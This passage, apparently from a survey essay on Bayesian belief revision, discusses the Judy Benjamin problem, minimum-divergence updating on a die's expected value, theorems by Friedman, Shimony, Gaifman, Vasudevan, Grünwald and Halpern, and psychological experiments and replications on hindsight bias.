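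Even with continuity, Williams's point doesn't single out 0.533, because many curves run smoothly from 1/2 to 2/3. Van Fraassen returned to the case in 1986 with R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman, taking agreement with conditioning at certainty as their first principle. According to *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019), the three then found two other measures of closeness that also reduce to Jeffrey's rule on a partition and look just as reasonable, but give Judy different answers. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen concludes that reason may not dictate an answer even to a person who has decided to follow a rule.

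Measures of closeness disagreed about the juror's table too, but the gap here is easier to calculate. Eva and colleagues give formulas for four f-divergences, including the chi-squared divergence, for which f(u) = (u − 1)². With Judy's prior they yield these values for Blue:

| Measure to minimise | Odds of 3 to 1 | Limit as the odds grow |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse I-divergence | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 | 0.667 |
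| I-divergence | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.556 | 0.667 |

### Adams conditioning

Classical Bayesians have largely ignored changes of conditional belief. Bradley argued in 2005 that such a change can be basic, meaning that it need not come from conditioning on some fact, and proposed a rule for it. The rule is called Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Let A be the supposition, and let B1, ..., Bn be the possibilities within it whose probabilities given A have changed. Then for every event C,

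P*(C) = P(C | not A) P(not A) + [sum over i of P(C | A and Bi) × P*(Bi | A) × P(A)].

The old probability P(A) appears on the right, so the rule does not change the probability of the supposition A. If A is "Red", Judy assigns 1/2 to Blue, 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 to Red headquarters and 1/8 to Red Second Company.

Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), point out that this update applies Jeffrey's rule to a partition of three regions, whose new probabilities are 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. They conclude that Jeffrey's rule is enough to handle the case, which philosophers had taken to show the opposite. They derive the three probabilities by requiring that Judy accept the 3 to 1 ratio, keep her probabilities given each region, and keep her probability of Red, since she has heard nothing that seems relevant to it.

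The philosopher Jon Williamson objected that the last requirement begs the question. Douven and Romeijn replied that a person who reports an intuitive verdict isn't arguing for it, and so doesn't beg the question. Their solution is a good account of introspective updating. If Judy asks herself whether the message bears on Blue and judges that it doesn't, she should end with a probability of 1/2 for Blue, by Jeffrey's rule. But the solution doesn't help her if she has no opinion on that question and hoped a formula would settle it.

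There is also a formula that gives 1/2. The inverse I-divergence splits into the same two parts as before, but with the old probabilities as weights:

I(P,Q) = [0.5 log(0.5/x) + 0.5 log(0.5/(1 − x))] + 0.5 × (the inverse divergence between the two splits of Red).

The right-hand term no longer contains x, so moving probability out of Red does not reduce it, and the minimum is at x = 1/2. The two axioms of Dietrich and colleagues also single out Adams conditioning for such news, since a constraint on the split of Red does not constrain how likely Red is. Wroński (2016), in *Belief update methods and rules*, compared several methods on this case and others and found that the inverse divergence often does at least as well as the others.

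### Sundowners and a robbery

Douven and Romeijn answer Williams's point about certainty by denying that learning "if you are in Red, you are in the headquarters area" amounts to learning "you are not in the Red Second Company area". In their example, two sisters, Sarah and Marian, plan to have drinks at sunset at the Westcliff hotel. Sarah thinks it may rain but expects they could then sit inside. Marian learns from the hotel that a wedding party will take the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff."

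Suppose Sarah's probability of rain was 0.3, and her probability of having the drinks if it rained was 0.9. If she conditions only on the fact that rain and drinks won't both happen, her probability of rain falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. But hearing about a wedding wouldn't make anyone that confident of dry weather.

Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah also learns from Marian's remark that something will make the inside area unavailable if it rains, and that she regards the cause as unconnected with the weather. If she conditions on this as well, her probability of rain stays at 0.3. This is a convincing defence of conditioning, and it shifts the question about Judy to what exactly she has learned. In the case of certainty, she should condition on all of it, and she may have learned more from the officer's remark than that one quadrant is ruled out.

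Douven and Romeijn's other example shows that keeping the supposition fixed can be wrong too. A jeweller has been shot and robbed of a watch. Kate thinks Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate reasonably becomes more confident that Henry is not the robber, and her opinion about the shooting doesn't change.

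Douven and Romeijn propose a weighted Hellinger distance for a person who holds both opinions firmly and has to trade one against the other. The weights express how reluctant the person is to change the probability of each possibility. In their numerical example, which can be read as a variant of Kate's story, "robber" starts at 0.80 and "shooter" at 0.20, and the news puts the odds at 3 to 1 that the robber was also the shooter. With equal weights, "robber" falls to 0.71 and "shooter" rises to 0.68. With a weight of 100 on the two possibilities in which Henry is the shooter, "shooter" stays at 0.20 and "robber" falls to 0.13. Douven and Romeijn accept that choosing the weights may be an art, so Kate still has to judge for herself how reluctant she is to change each probability.

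### An argument from accuracy

Eva and colleagues use accuracy to look for a single rule for everyone. They argue that, of the distributions that fit the message, Judy should choose the one she expects to be least inaccurate, judging by her old probabilities. If she measures inaccuracy by the logarithmic score, this means minimising the inverse divergence, as Levinstein had found for Jeffrey's rule. They add that no other f-divergence matches the expected inaccuracy for any strictly proper score, meaning a score by which people always expect their own probabilities to do best.

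The result rests on a fact that Csiszár used to support the I-projection, namely that only one measure is both an f-divergence and a Bregman distance. Csiszár measured from the new distribution to the old one, while Eva and colleagues measure in the opposite direction because they judge accuracy by the old probabilities. The same theorem therefore supports 0.533 in Csiszár's direction and 1/2 in theirs. The directions are easy to confuse. McCutcheon (2019), in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization*, discusses problems in a proofs version of Eva and colleagues' paper, which had tried to justify the I-projection instead.

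When the learned conditional probability is 1, the inverse divergence is infinite for every candidate, because every candidate gives zero to a quadrant that had probability 1/4. Eva and colleagues condition in that case, so the probability of Blue jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. They defend treating certainty differently by arguing that only certainty rules out a possibility. The jump will still trouble anyone who thinks that learning a value of 0.999999 is nearly the same as learning a value of 1.

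They also grant that the probability of Blue should sometimes change. In their example, a scientist, Lena, learns that one of her hypotheses makes a certain experimental result much more probable than she had thought. The hypothesis should become more probable if she expects the result, less probable if she expects the opposite, and stay as probable as before if she has no view. Eva and colleagues separate interpreting the news from updating on it. Lena first decides whether the news includes "the hypothesis is now more probable" or "less probable", adds that as a constraint, and then minimises the inverse divergence.

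The added constraint requires the hypothesis to become more probable than before, but does not determine by how much. The inverse divergence is smallest when the hypothesis keeps its old probability, so a smaller increase always gives a closer distribution, and no closest distribution exists. Lena has to choose the size of the increase herself.

How Judy interprets the message matters more than the choice of measure. Eva and colleagues prove that if she counts "Red is still 1/2" as part of what she has learned, every f-divergence gives the same answer, 1/2 for Blue. The officer did say that he couldn't tell where she was, which she might take as advice to stay undecided. The measures in the table above disagree only if she takes the 3 to 1 ratio as all she has learned. That disagreement is about the updating rule. Proponents of the other solutions use ordinary conditioning but disagree about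 what the message was evidence of.

### Where the officer's odds came from

Suppose Judy told the officer that she could see a water tower, and he knows that one is visible from 30 per cent of the Red headquarters area and 10 per cent of the Red Second Company area. These figures are enough to give his 3 to 1 odds for headquarters over Second Company. The probability that Judy is in Blue also depends on how much of the Blue area has a view of a tower, which the officer hadn't mentioned when the radio failed. If the figure for Blue is 20 per cent, this probability stays at 1/2. At 30 per cent it rises to 0.6, and at 10 per cent it falls to 1/3. The I-projection would be right if the figure were about 22.8 per cent. People who answer 1/2 are in effect assuming that a tower is visible as often from Blue as it is on average from Red. That is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about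 the towers, but the officer didn't give that information.

Grove and Halpern, in *Probability Update* (1997), make the missing assumptions explicit. They treat the message as a statement about the officer's probabilities and object to reading it as an order to Judy to make her own probability 3/4. Judy's own probabilities did not fit the statement before she heard it. In a larger space that includes everything the officer might believe, the message is an event that Judy can condition on.

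Their space contains every way of distributing probability over the four quadrants, and Judy starts by treating all these distributions as equally likely to be the officer's. He always truthfully reports his odds between the two Red quadrants, rounded to some degree, and never sends any other kind of message. Judy trusts him, so her probability for a quadrant is the average of the probabilities he might have for it.

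Under these assumptions, how the officer divides Red between its two quadrants is independent of how much probability he gives Red as a whole. Judy therefore learns nothing about his probability of Blue from his odds, and the average of that probability stays at 1/2 whatever odds he names.

The result holds even for a stated probability of 1, which Grove and Halpern read as "1, or as near as makes no difference", so they reject Williams's step from that message to "you are not in the Red Second Company area". The officer may give that quadrant a tiny probability because he thinks Judy is almost certainly in the headquarters area if she is in Red, or because he thinks she is hardly likely to be in Red at all. Judy's probability for Blue rises to 2/3 if she learns only that his probability for the quadrant is tiny, but stays at 1/2 if she learns that it is a tiny share of his probability for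 Red.

The same difference arises when the officer knows exactly where Judy is. Suppose she asks him, "Am I in the Red Second Company area?", and he answers no. Conditioning gives Blue a probability of 2/3. Suppose instead that his orders are to name one Red quadrant that she is not in. If she is in Red, he must name the other Red quadrant, and if she is in Blue, he tosses a coin to choose. Suppose he names the Second Company area. Blue had a probability of 1/2 and would have led to this message half the time, which makes 1/4. The Red headquarters area had a probability of 1/4 and would always have led to it, which also makes 1/4. The probability of Blue is therefore 1/2. In both cases Judy becomes certain that she isn't in the Second Company area, but the probability of Blue depends on how she learned this. The second case is like the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a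 losing door.

### An officer who gathers evidence

McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, rejects both 0.533 and a general answer of 1/2. If the officer always reports his Red odds and nothing else, the I-projection makes the probability of Blue rise or stay the same whatever he reports, as Grove and Halpern had objected. McCutcheon finds Grove and Halpern's own assumption of equally likely distributions unrealistic. Under that assumption, the officer's probability of Blue is about 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001, although an officer with good evidence that Judy was in Red would give Blue a probability of almost zero. It is also not obvious how to adapt the approach if Judy starts with 2/5 for Blue or knows how well informed the officer is.

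McCutcheon argues against Douven and Romeijn by comparing two ways of giving the same news. The officer might say, "If you are in Red, you are certainly not in the Second Company area." Or he might say, "If you aren't in the Red headquarters area, you are certainly not in the Red Second Company area." Given suitable reporting habits, he would say either one exactly when he had ruled out the Red Second Company area and nothing else. Keeping the probability of the if-clause fixed gives Blue 1/2 after the first statement. After the second, it keeps the Red headquarters area at 1/4, which gives Blue 3/4.

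McCutcheon's own view starts from how an officer rules places out. When Judy isn't in a region, evidence is more likely to eliminate it if it was improbable to begin with. An improbable region therefore gains more from not being eliminated. Suppose one of two equally good poker players holds 98 per cent of the chips. An onlooker who leaves for a few minutes and returns to find both still playing should give the player with fewer chips more than a 2 per cent chance of winning. Likewise, if the officer has eliminated only the Red Second Company area, the odds between Blue and the Red headquarters area should move from 2 to 1 towards even, and the probability of Blue should end between 1/2 and 2/3.

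To estimate how far, McCutcheon simulated the officer's changing opinions as a game with four players, one for each quadrant, who start with $250 each. In every hand, each remaining player puts in a small random stake and a fair roll picks the winner. A player's share of the money represents the officer's current probability for that quadrant. McCutcheon then averaged the two Blue players' share over the moments when the Red players' money was in a given ratio.

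| Length of the game | Blue, at 3 to 1 | Blue, at certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 hands | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| 250,000 hands | 0.492 | 0.653 |

A longer game represents an officer who may have gathered more evidence. The same message can therefore raise or lower the probability of Blue, depending on how much Judy thinks he knows. McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical answer, because the story doesn't specify this. The simulation also depends on a choice of model, but the conclusion doesn't require the model to be exact. The water tower example supports the same conclusion with a much simpler argument.

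### Two defences of 0.533

Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports the I-projection and that its opponents misapply independence assumptions. Grove and Halpern's answer does depend on independence between the officer's split of Red and his probability of Blue, and they derive it from one choice of starting distribution. In some situations, the split of Red and the probability of Blue are plainly connected.

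Suppose the army dropped a thousand soldiers, including Judy, and each was equally likely to land in any quadrant, independently of the others. An observer reports that exactly three quarters of those who landed in Red were in the headquarters area. Such an uneven split is more likely among a few soldiers than among many, so the report is evidence that fewer landed in Red. If Judy conditions on it, the expected share of soldiers in Blue is 0.533, and so is her probability of being in Blue. The I-projection gives the right answer here because of the factor K, which measures how fast the probability of such a split falls as the number in Red grows. The duty officer's report is different, because it concerned one lost patrol and wasn't based on a count of soldiers.

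Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the I-projection by arguing that Judy is being charitable to her informant, not trying to stay as uncertain as possible. She assumes that his report leaves out nothing relevant. The defence therefore rests on the evidence rather than the formula, since Judy would have no reason to make that assumption if she thought the officer had been cut off mid-sentence. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, re-examines the example that led Vasudevan to this reading and adds a new one that favours Douven and Romeijn's inverse divergence. McCutcheon uses both examples to reach a different account of what a person must assume about the message for the I-projection to be right.

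## A die with an average of five: learning an expected value

Judy's officer told her a conditional probability, but a person can also learn an expected value. The expected value of a die is the sum of its six numbers, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone thinks a die is fair, which would make its expected value 3.5, and then learns that the expected value is 5. They now want to know how likely a six is.

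The news doesn't rule out any face, so the person can't condition on it. It gives no probabilities for a partition either, so Jeffrey's rule doesn't apply directly. Many distributions fit the news. A die that always lands on 5 has an expected value of 5, and so does one that lands equally often on 4, 5 and 6.

### The closest distribution

The I-projection makes each face more likely than the one before by the same factor:

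R(x) = c × r^x,

where c makes the six probabilities add up to 1. As r rises from near zero, the average rises smoothly from 1 towards 6, so exactly one value of r gives an average of 5. That value is about 1.877.

The proof for the thief and the two clues also shows that R is closest to P. Since P gives every face 1/6, log(R(x)/P(x)) is log(6c) + x log r, so its average under any distribution depends only on the average roll. Any other distribution Q with an average of 5 is therefore further from P than R is, by the amount I(Q,R).

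| Measure to minimise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-divergence | 0.0205 | 0.0385 | 0.0723 | 0.1357 | 0.2548 | 0.4781 |
| Inverse I-divergence | 0.0435 | 0.0534 | 0.0690 | 0.0976 | 0.1667 | 0.5698 |

The I-projection has a divergence of 0.424 from the prior, compared with 0.693 for the die that lands equally often on 4, 5 and 6. As in Judy's case, the result depends on the direction of the divergence, and minimizing it in the opposite direction raises the probability of a six from 0.48 to 0.57.

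### Friedman and Shimony's theorem

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found that these answers conflict with conditioning. Suppose the person's possibilities also include learning each possible average, and the person gives each of these events a probability before the news. As with the radio listener, the prior must then equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by those probabilities.

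A short calculation shows that the I-projections can't meet this requirement. Compare faces 1 and 6 together with faces 3 and 4 together. In any distribution of the form c × r^x, the difference between the two totals is

c(r + r^6) − c(r^3 + r^4) = c r (1 − r^2)(1 − r^3).

If r is below 1, both brackets are positive. If r is above 1, both are negative, so their product is still positive. The difference is zero only when r is 1, which gives the fair die. For an average of 5, faces 1 and 6 have a total probability of 0.499, and faces 3 and 4 have 0.208.

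Each pair has a total prior probability of 1/3. The posteriors can average back to this only if the person gives no weight to any posterior in which 1 and 6 are together more probable than the other pair. So the person must have assigned probability one, in advance, to learning that the average is 3.5, which would tell them nothing new.

Friedman and Shimony's proof assumed that one outcome equals the prior average, as 2 does on a three-sided die. Shimony extended the result in 1973 to any quantity with at least three different values. With only two values, the average determines the probability of each, so learning the average gives the probabilities of a partition and Jeffrey's rule applies directly.

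Friedman and Shimony suggested that one could avoid the difficulty by denying that "I will learn an average of 5" has a probability. Jaynes agreed that it had none in the problem as they stated it, and said that one must first define the propositions and the sample space precisely. But anyone who denies that it has a probability can't also defend the formula as a kind of conditioning.

### Counting long runs of rolls

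Skyrms offered such a defence in 1985. The larger space consists of long sequences of rolls, all equally likely. The person discards every sequence whose average is not 5 and looks at how often each face occurs in the rest. With two rolls, the surviving sequences are 4 then 6, 5 then 5, and 6 then 4, so faces 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely. With more rolls, the frequencies approach the I-projection:

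| Rolls averaging 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.268 | 0.461 |
| Limit | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |

The convergence occurs because rolls can come in more orders when their frequencies have higher entropy. In a long run, nearly all the sequences that average 5 therefore have frequencies close to the highest-entropy set with that average.

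The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replied in 1986 by applying Friedman and Shimony's theorem to this space. If all sequences are equally likely, a long run is almost certain to average about 3.5. Ten rolls average exactly 5 about once in 700 runs, and 100 rolls do so about once in 10^20 runs. Conditioning agrees with the formula only in a model where the person was practically certain that the average would be 3.5. Seidenfeld concluded that maximum entropy is not an extension of Bayesian conditioning.

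Skyrms's result is consistent with the theorem because the match is only approximate for any finite number of rolls. As the number of rolls grows, the match improves, but the probability of learning that the average is anything except roughly 3.5 approaches zero.

The result also applies only to a roll from the run. If someone certain that the die is fair hears that 100 past rolls averaged 5, they should still give each face probability 1/6 on the next roll, because the rolls are independent. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, make the same point about a coin. They add that, in Jaynes's framework, a surprising enough average can lead a person to discard the old probabilities and choose new ones.

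### Probability one and certainty

Yu defends Skyrms by distinguishing probability one from certainty. In an infinite space, a possible event can have probability zero, such as an endless series of fair coin tosses coming up heads every time. So a person using Skyrms's space doesn't rule out an average of 5, and can revise their opinions on learning it. Arthur Hobson had defended the formula similarly in 1972, arguing that even a prediction with probability one is only the best available on the data and may turn out wrong.

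This is mathematically correct, but most of the difficulty remains. Someone with probability one for an average of 3.5 bets and decides what to investigate exactly as someone who is certain would. They consider a dollar a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the average is 3.5, and they would pay nothing to find out the average.

Conditioning on an event of probability zero also requires dividing zero by zero. Skyrms avoids this by using long finite runs and taking a limit, but the result then depends on being absolutely certain that the die is fair. Suppose the person allows a one-in-a-million chance that the die is loaded and, if it is, regards every set of six probabilities as equally likely. A loaded die would then average exactly 5 over 100 rolls about once in 2,000 runs, while a fair die would do so about once in 10^20. After 100 rolls averaging 5, the odds are more than ten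 billion to one that the die is loaded.

The person's new probabilities then come almost entirely from the loaded dice. As the run grows, these probabilities approach the average of all the sets of six probabilities with an expected value of 5. Every such set is a mixture of five extreme cases. One die always lands on 5, and each of the other four lands only on 6 and a different face from 1 to 4, in proportions that average 5. The average of these five cases gives probabilities of 0.040, 0.050, 0.067, 0.100, 0.200 and 0.543 for the six faces. So a tiny doubt about fairness raises the probability of a six from 0.478 to 0.543.

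Yu also argues that if the theorem is a problem, it is a problem for every extended space. Fixing any two of the prior, the updating rule and the probabilities of future evidence restricts the third, so any extended space commits a person to some opinion about what they will learn. Yu invents a rule that divides the probability between the two whole numbers nearest to the announced average. For an average of 4.3, it gives face 4 a probability of 0.7 and face 5 a probability of 0.3. A person who wants this rule to agree with conditioning must also have particular opinions about the evidence, and Yu sees no difference in kind between those opinions and certainty that the average will be 3.5.

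But the I-projection agrees with conditioning only for a person who expects to learn nothing. Yu's rule, though strange, agrees with conditioning for a person who does expect to learn something, because they think the averages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely to be announced. Each announcement makes one face certain, and the six posteriors average back to 1/6 for every face. (Yu's figures for this rule are mistaken. They give a 43 per cent chance of hearing an average of 2 or less, which would mean a roll of 1 or 2, but those two faces started with a total probability of only 1/3.) A person who considers every set of six probabilities equally likely also expects to learn something, since the expected value then has about a 12 per cent chance of lying below 2.5 or above 4.5.

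Yu rightly says that it would be arbitrary to demand equal probabilities for all possible averages, because the same demand for the variance would require a different formula. But the objection requires only some positive probability of learning an average other than 3.5.

### A change one can see coming

Gaifman and Vasudevan's main objection does not depend on probabilities of future evidence. They call an updating method deceptive if some event becomes less probable whatever the person learns, unless the news leaves all the person's probabilities unchanged. A fair die initially has a 2/3 probability of landing on 2, 3, 4 or 5. Minimising the I-divergence lowers that probability for every average except 3.5, and for an average of 5 it falls to 0.501.

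They imagine that Ann uses this method and that the die's true expected value is already written on a piece of paper for her to read. Before looking, she can work out that her probability for "2, 3, 4 or 5" will either fall or stay the same. Her present probability should therefore already be below 2/3, unless she is sure the value is 3.5, in which case she has no reason to look.

Ann can also lose money this way. Suppose she pays $66.67 for a ticket worth $100 if the next roll is 2, 3, 4 or 5. She then reads an average of 5 and sells the ticket at her new fair price of $50.14, losing $16.53 whatever the roll. If she had read an average of 3.5, she would have broken even, and no average she could have read would have made her a profit.

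The predictable rise in Judy's probability of Blue is the same fault. Seidenfeld had proved that, for any conditional probability a person might learn, minimising the I-divergence never raises the probability of the if-clause. Gaifman and Vasudevan give another proof, which uses the same trade-off that raised the probability of Blue and also covers the chi-squared divergence.

With averages, the fault depends on the numbers involved. Gaifman and Vasudevan prove that, when all outcomes are equally likely at first, a method can be deceptive only if some smaller group of outcomes has the same average as the whole set. They mistakenly offer a die with a 7 in place of the 6 as an example with no such group. Its six faces average 11/3, and so do the faces 2, 4 and 5, whose total probability falls whatever the announced average. A die with an 8 in place of the 6 would be a correct example.

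They consider deceptiveness worse than a mere failure to agree with conditioning in a larger space, and on the die with an 8 the method has only the milder fault. But Ann could still lose money on that die by trading several tickets at once. For any distribution of the form c × r^x, the probabilities of 1 and 5, minus twice the probability of 3, come to

c r (1 − r^2)^2,

which is positive unless r is 1. Before the news, a ticket on 1 and a ticket on 5 together cost the same as two tickets on 3. After any news that changes Ann's mind, they cost more. If she sells the pair and buys the two tickets on 3, she will lose money when she reverses the trades. The milder fault therefore exposes her to the same kind of loss.

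Gaifman and Vasudevan raise another problem for someone who can choose which average to learn. Suppose each face also carries a red number, which swaps 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6. If the person learns that the black numbers average 5, the faces with a black 2, 3, 4 or 5 have a total probability of 0.501. If they learn instead that the red numbers average 5, that total is 0.792. Learning the black average, whatever its value, never raises the total above 2/3, and learning the red average never lowers it below 2/3. The person could therefore decide which way to bet on these faces by choosing which average to learn.

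Jaynes had an answer to this. He applied the formula only when the person believes that the averages include "all the constraints actually operating in the random experiment". For a die, he gave a physical reason to use the ordinary numbers. Hollowing out the spots moves the centre of gravity towards the faces with fewer spots. Opposite faces differ by one, three or five spots, so the probabilities should rise steadily with the number of spots. Gaifman and Vasudevan accept this defence for choosing a starting distribution, but they point out that, on Jaynes's view, a person who gets new information of this kind starts again instead of updating the old distribution.

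Jaynes's physical reason applies only to slight biases, however. If the probabilities rose by equal steps from one face to the next, an average above 4.67 would make the probability of a 1 negative, so a die that averages 5 must be biased by something other than hollow spots.

### Which messages conditioning can match

The theorems so far concern averages and conditional probabilities, but simpler messages cause the same problem. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern compare updating in a "naive" space, which contains only the outcomes, with conditioning in a "sophisticated" space, which also contains the messages a person might receive. They assume that messages are accurate, meaning that if a message gives an event a probability of 0.8, the event has that probability given that the message arrives.

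When messages report only that some event occurred, conditioning in the small space is guaranteed to give the right answer only if no two possible messages overlap. When a message gives probabilities on a partition, Jeffrey's rule is right if and only if, within each member of the partition, the message was equally likely to arrive under every outcome. For example, if a message gives "at least 4" a probability of 0.8, the rule requires that the message was as likely to arrive after a 4 as after a 5 or a 6. This requirement is the J-condition, stated in terms of how the message came about.

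Grünwald and Halpern then consider the simplest messages that Jeffrey's rule can't handle, which give probabilities for two overlapping events, such as "at least 4" and "even" for the die. They call a message Jeffrey-like if updating on one of its probabilities produces the other. For example, a message that gives "at least 4" 0.8 and "even" 0.6 is Jeffrey-like, because two thirds of the high numbers and one third of the low ones are even, and 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 is 0.6. It would not be if it gave "even" 0.7. They prove that if a person might receive either of two messages about such events, and at least one isn't Jeffrey-like, then conditioning can't agree with minimum divergence on both.

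The odds ratio explains why. Suppose the die's faces are arranged in a table, with "at least 4" and "below 4" as rows and "even" and "odd" as columns. The prior has an odds ratio of 4, and the I-projection preserves it, as it did in the juror's table. If the two posteriors come from conditioning, the prior is a weighted average of them, so it lies on the straight line between them. Along that line, setting the odds ratio to 4 gives a quadratic equation. The prior and both posteriors satisfy it, and a quadratic equation with three solutions holds everywhere on the line. This happens only if all the tables on the line have the same conditional probabilities given the rows, or the same ones given the columns. Both posteriors are then Jeffrey updates of the prior, so both messages are Jeffrey-like.

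Jeffrey-like messages are rare. In a square where each point is a possible pair of probabilities, they occupy only two straight lines. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that minimum divergence agrees with conditioning only in special cases, but they make an exception for reports of the average of many observations, where the two methods nearly agree, as in Skyrms's long runs.

### Three meanings of "the expected value is 5"

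The person with the die may have learned any of several things from those words, and each calls for a different calculation.

The statement may describe the person's own new opinion, in which case they now consider $5 a fair price for a ticket that pays as many dollars as the number rolled. Hardly anyone could judge that price without first judging the six probabilities, and someone who has those probabilities doesn't need the formula. If the person did arrive at the price directly, they can ask what changed their mind. Suppose they suspect a weight that favours the six and leaves the other five faces in their old proportions. Those five faces average 3, so a six must have probability 2/3 to bring the average up to 5. This update is Jeffrey's rule on the partition "six" and "not six". The I-projection would suit someone who thinks that each extra spot raises a face's probability by the same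 factor.

The statement may instead be about a frequency, such as the average of many rolls. The I-projection is then correct for a roll from that run, provided the person was and remains sure that the die is fair. For the next roll after the run, the same person should keep 1/6 for every face. Someone who had any doubt about fairness should consider how the die might be loaded. In the example above, doing so gave a six a probability of 0.543.

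Finally, the statement may describe somebody else's belief. Suppose a friend has glimpsed the roll and says, "My expected value is 5." Half the time the friend sees the number clearly, and the other half sees only whether it is at least 4. The friend would name 5 after clearly seeing a 5, which had a probability of 1/12, or after seeing only that the number was at least 4, which had a probability of 1/12 for each of 4, 5 and 6. The new probabilities of 4, 5 and 6 are therefore 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

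| What the person has learned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own fair price is now $5, because they suspect a weight that favours the six | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.667 |
| A long run of a certainly fair die averaged 5, and this roll is from the run | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| The same, but this is the next roll | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
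| A long run of a possibly loaded die averaged 5, and this is the next roll | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.543 |
| A friend who glimpsed this roll expects 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

After the friend's remark, a five is twice as likely as a six, whereas the I-projection makes a six nearly twice as likely as a five. Friedman and Shimony's theorem also doesn't apply to the friend's case, because the person could expect to hear any of the six numbers, and the possible posteriors average to 1/6 for each face. To reach these posteriors, the person needed to know how often the friend sees clearly. If they had never thought about that before the friend spoke, they would have to judge it in hindsight, which is the weakness of retrospective conditioning.

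## Experiments on how people revise probabilities

Introspective updating requires people to report what they now believe, decide whether their conditional probabilities have changed, and sometimes work out what they would have thought before the news. For example, to learn anything from a friend's remark about a die, a person must judge, after hearing it, how often the friend sees clearly. Psychologists have tested all three abilities, and the most famous experiments concern hindsight. Diaconis and Zabell cited two of these against retrospective conditioning, in which a person assigns probabilities to the news as if it had not yet arrived.

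### Answering as if one didn't know

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students assigned probabilities to four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage, while others also read a sentence stating that one of the four had happened. This sentence was false for three quarters of the students who read it.

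Students who read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The first group gave a Gurkha victory 21 per cent, and students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38 per cent. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four different events. The stated outcome received a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

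This increase is not in itself a mistake. Fischhoff grants that people can learn from an outcome, as a reader might learn something about mountain warfare from a Gurkha victory. In another experiment, 80 students read the passages with an outcome attached and had to answer as they would have done without knowing it. The probability of the stated outcome still rose by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than in the earlier experiment. The average gain was only about 1 point for the Gurkha war, but about 13 for each of two clinical cases. Fischhoff attributes the weak result for the war to sampling error.

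Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied people who, unlike these students, had an earlier opinion to remember. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

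Suppose a doctor thinks a new procedure is equally likely to be good or poor, and then a colleague reports favourably on it. Before hearing the report, the doctor would have given it a probability of 0.4 if the procedure was good and 0.1 if it was poor. The report should therefore raise the probability of "good" to 0.8. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If hindsight doubles the odds of the report under both hypotheses, 0.4 becomes 0.57 and 0.1 becomes 0.18. The ratio between them falls from 4 to about 3.1, and the probability of "good" rises only to 0.76 instead of 0.8.

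But the report may also have affected the doctor's memory of the starting probability. If the doctor now thinks "good" had a probability of 0.6 all along, applying the ratio of 4 raises it to 0.86, which counts the news twice. The two errors push in opposite directions, and the doctor cannot tell which is larger.

### Replications

Chen and colleagues closely replicated the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome, using 890 participants (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021). They found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, by Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, reports that a 2004 meta-analysis of 252 effects from 95 studies found a mean of 0.39.

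Seda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and report in *Hindsight Bias* (2025) that judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome did not differ significantly. Pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12. The reported confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is lopsided around that figure, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

The replication database kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one successful replication of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, by Chen and colleagues, and two failed ones, by Seda and colleagues and by Pinto in 2024. Seda and colleagues and Pinto both added a test of depressive symptoms and describe their main result in nearly the same words, so the two studies may use the same data. Hindsight bias is probably real on average, but a doctor shouldn't expect it to have a fixed size that could be subtracted.

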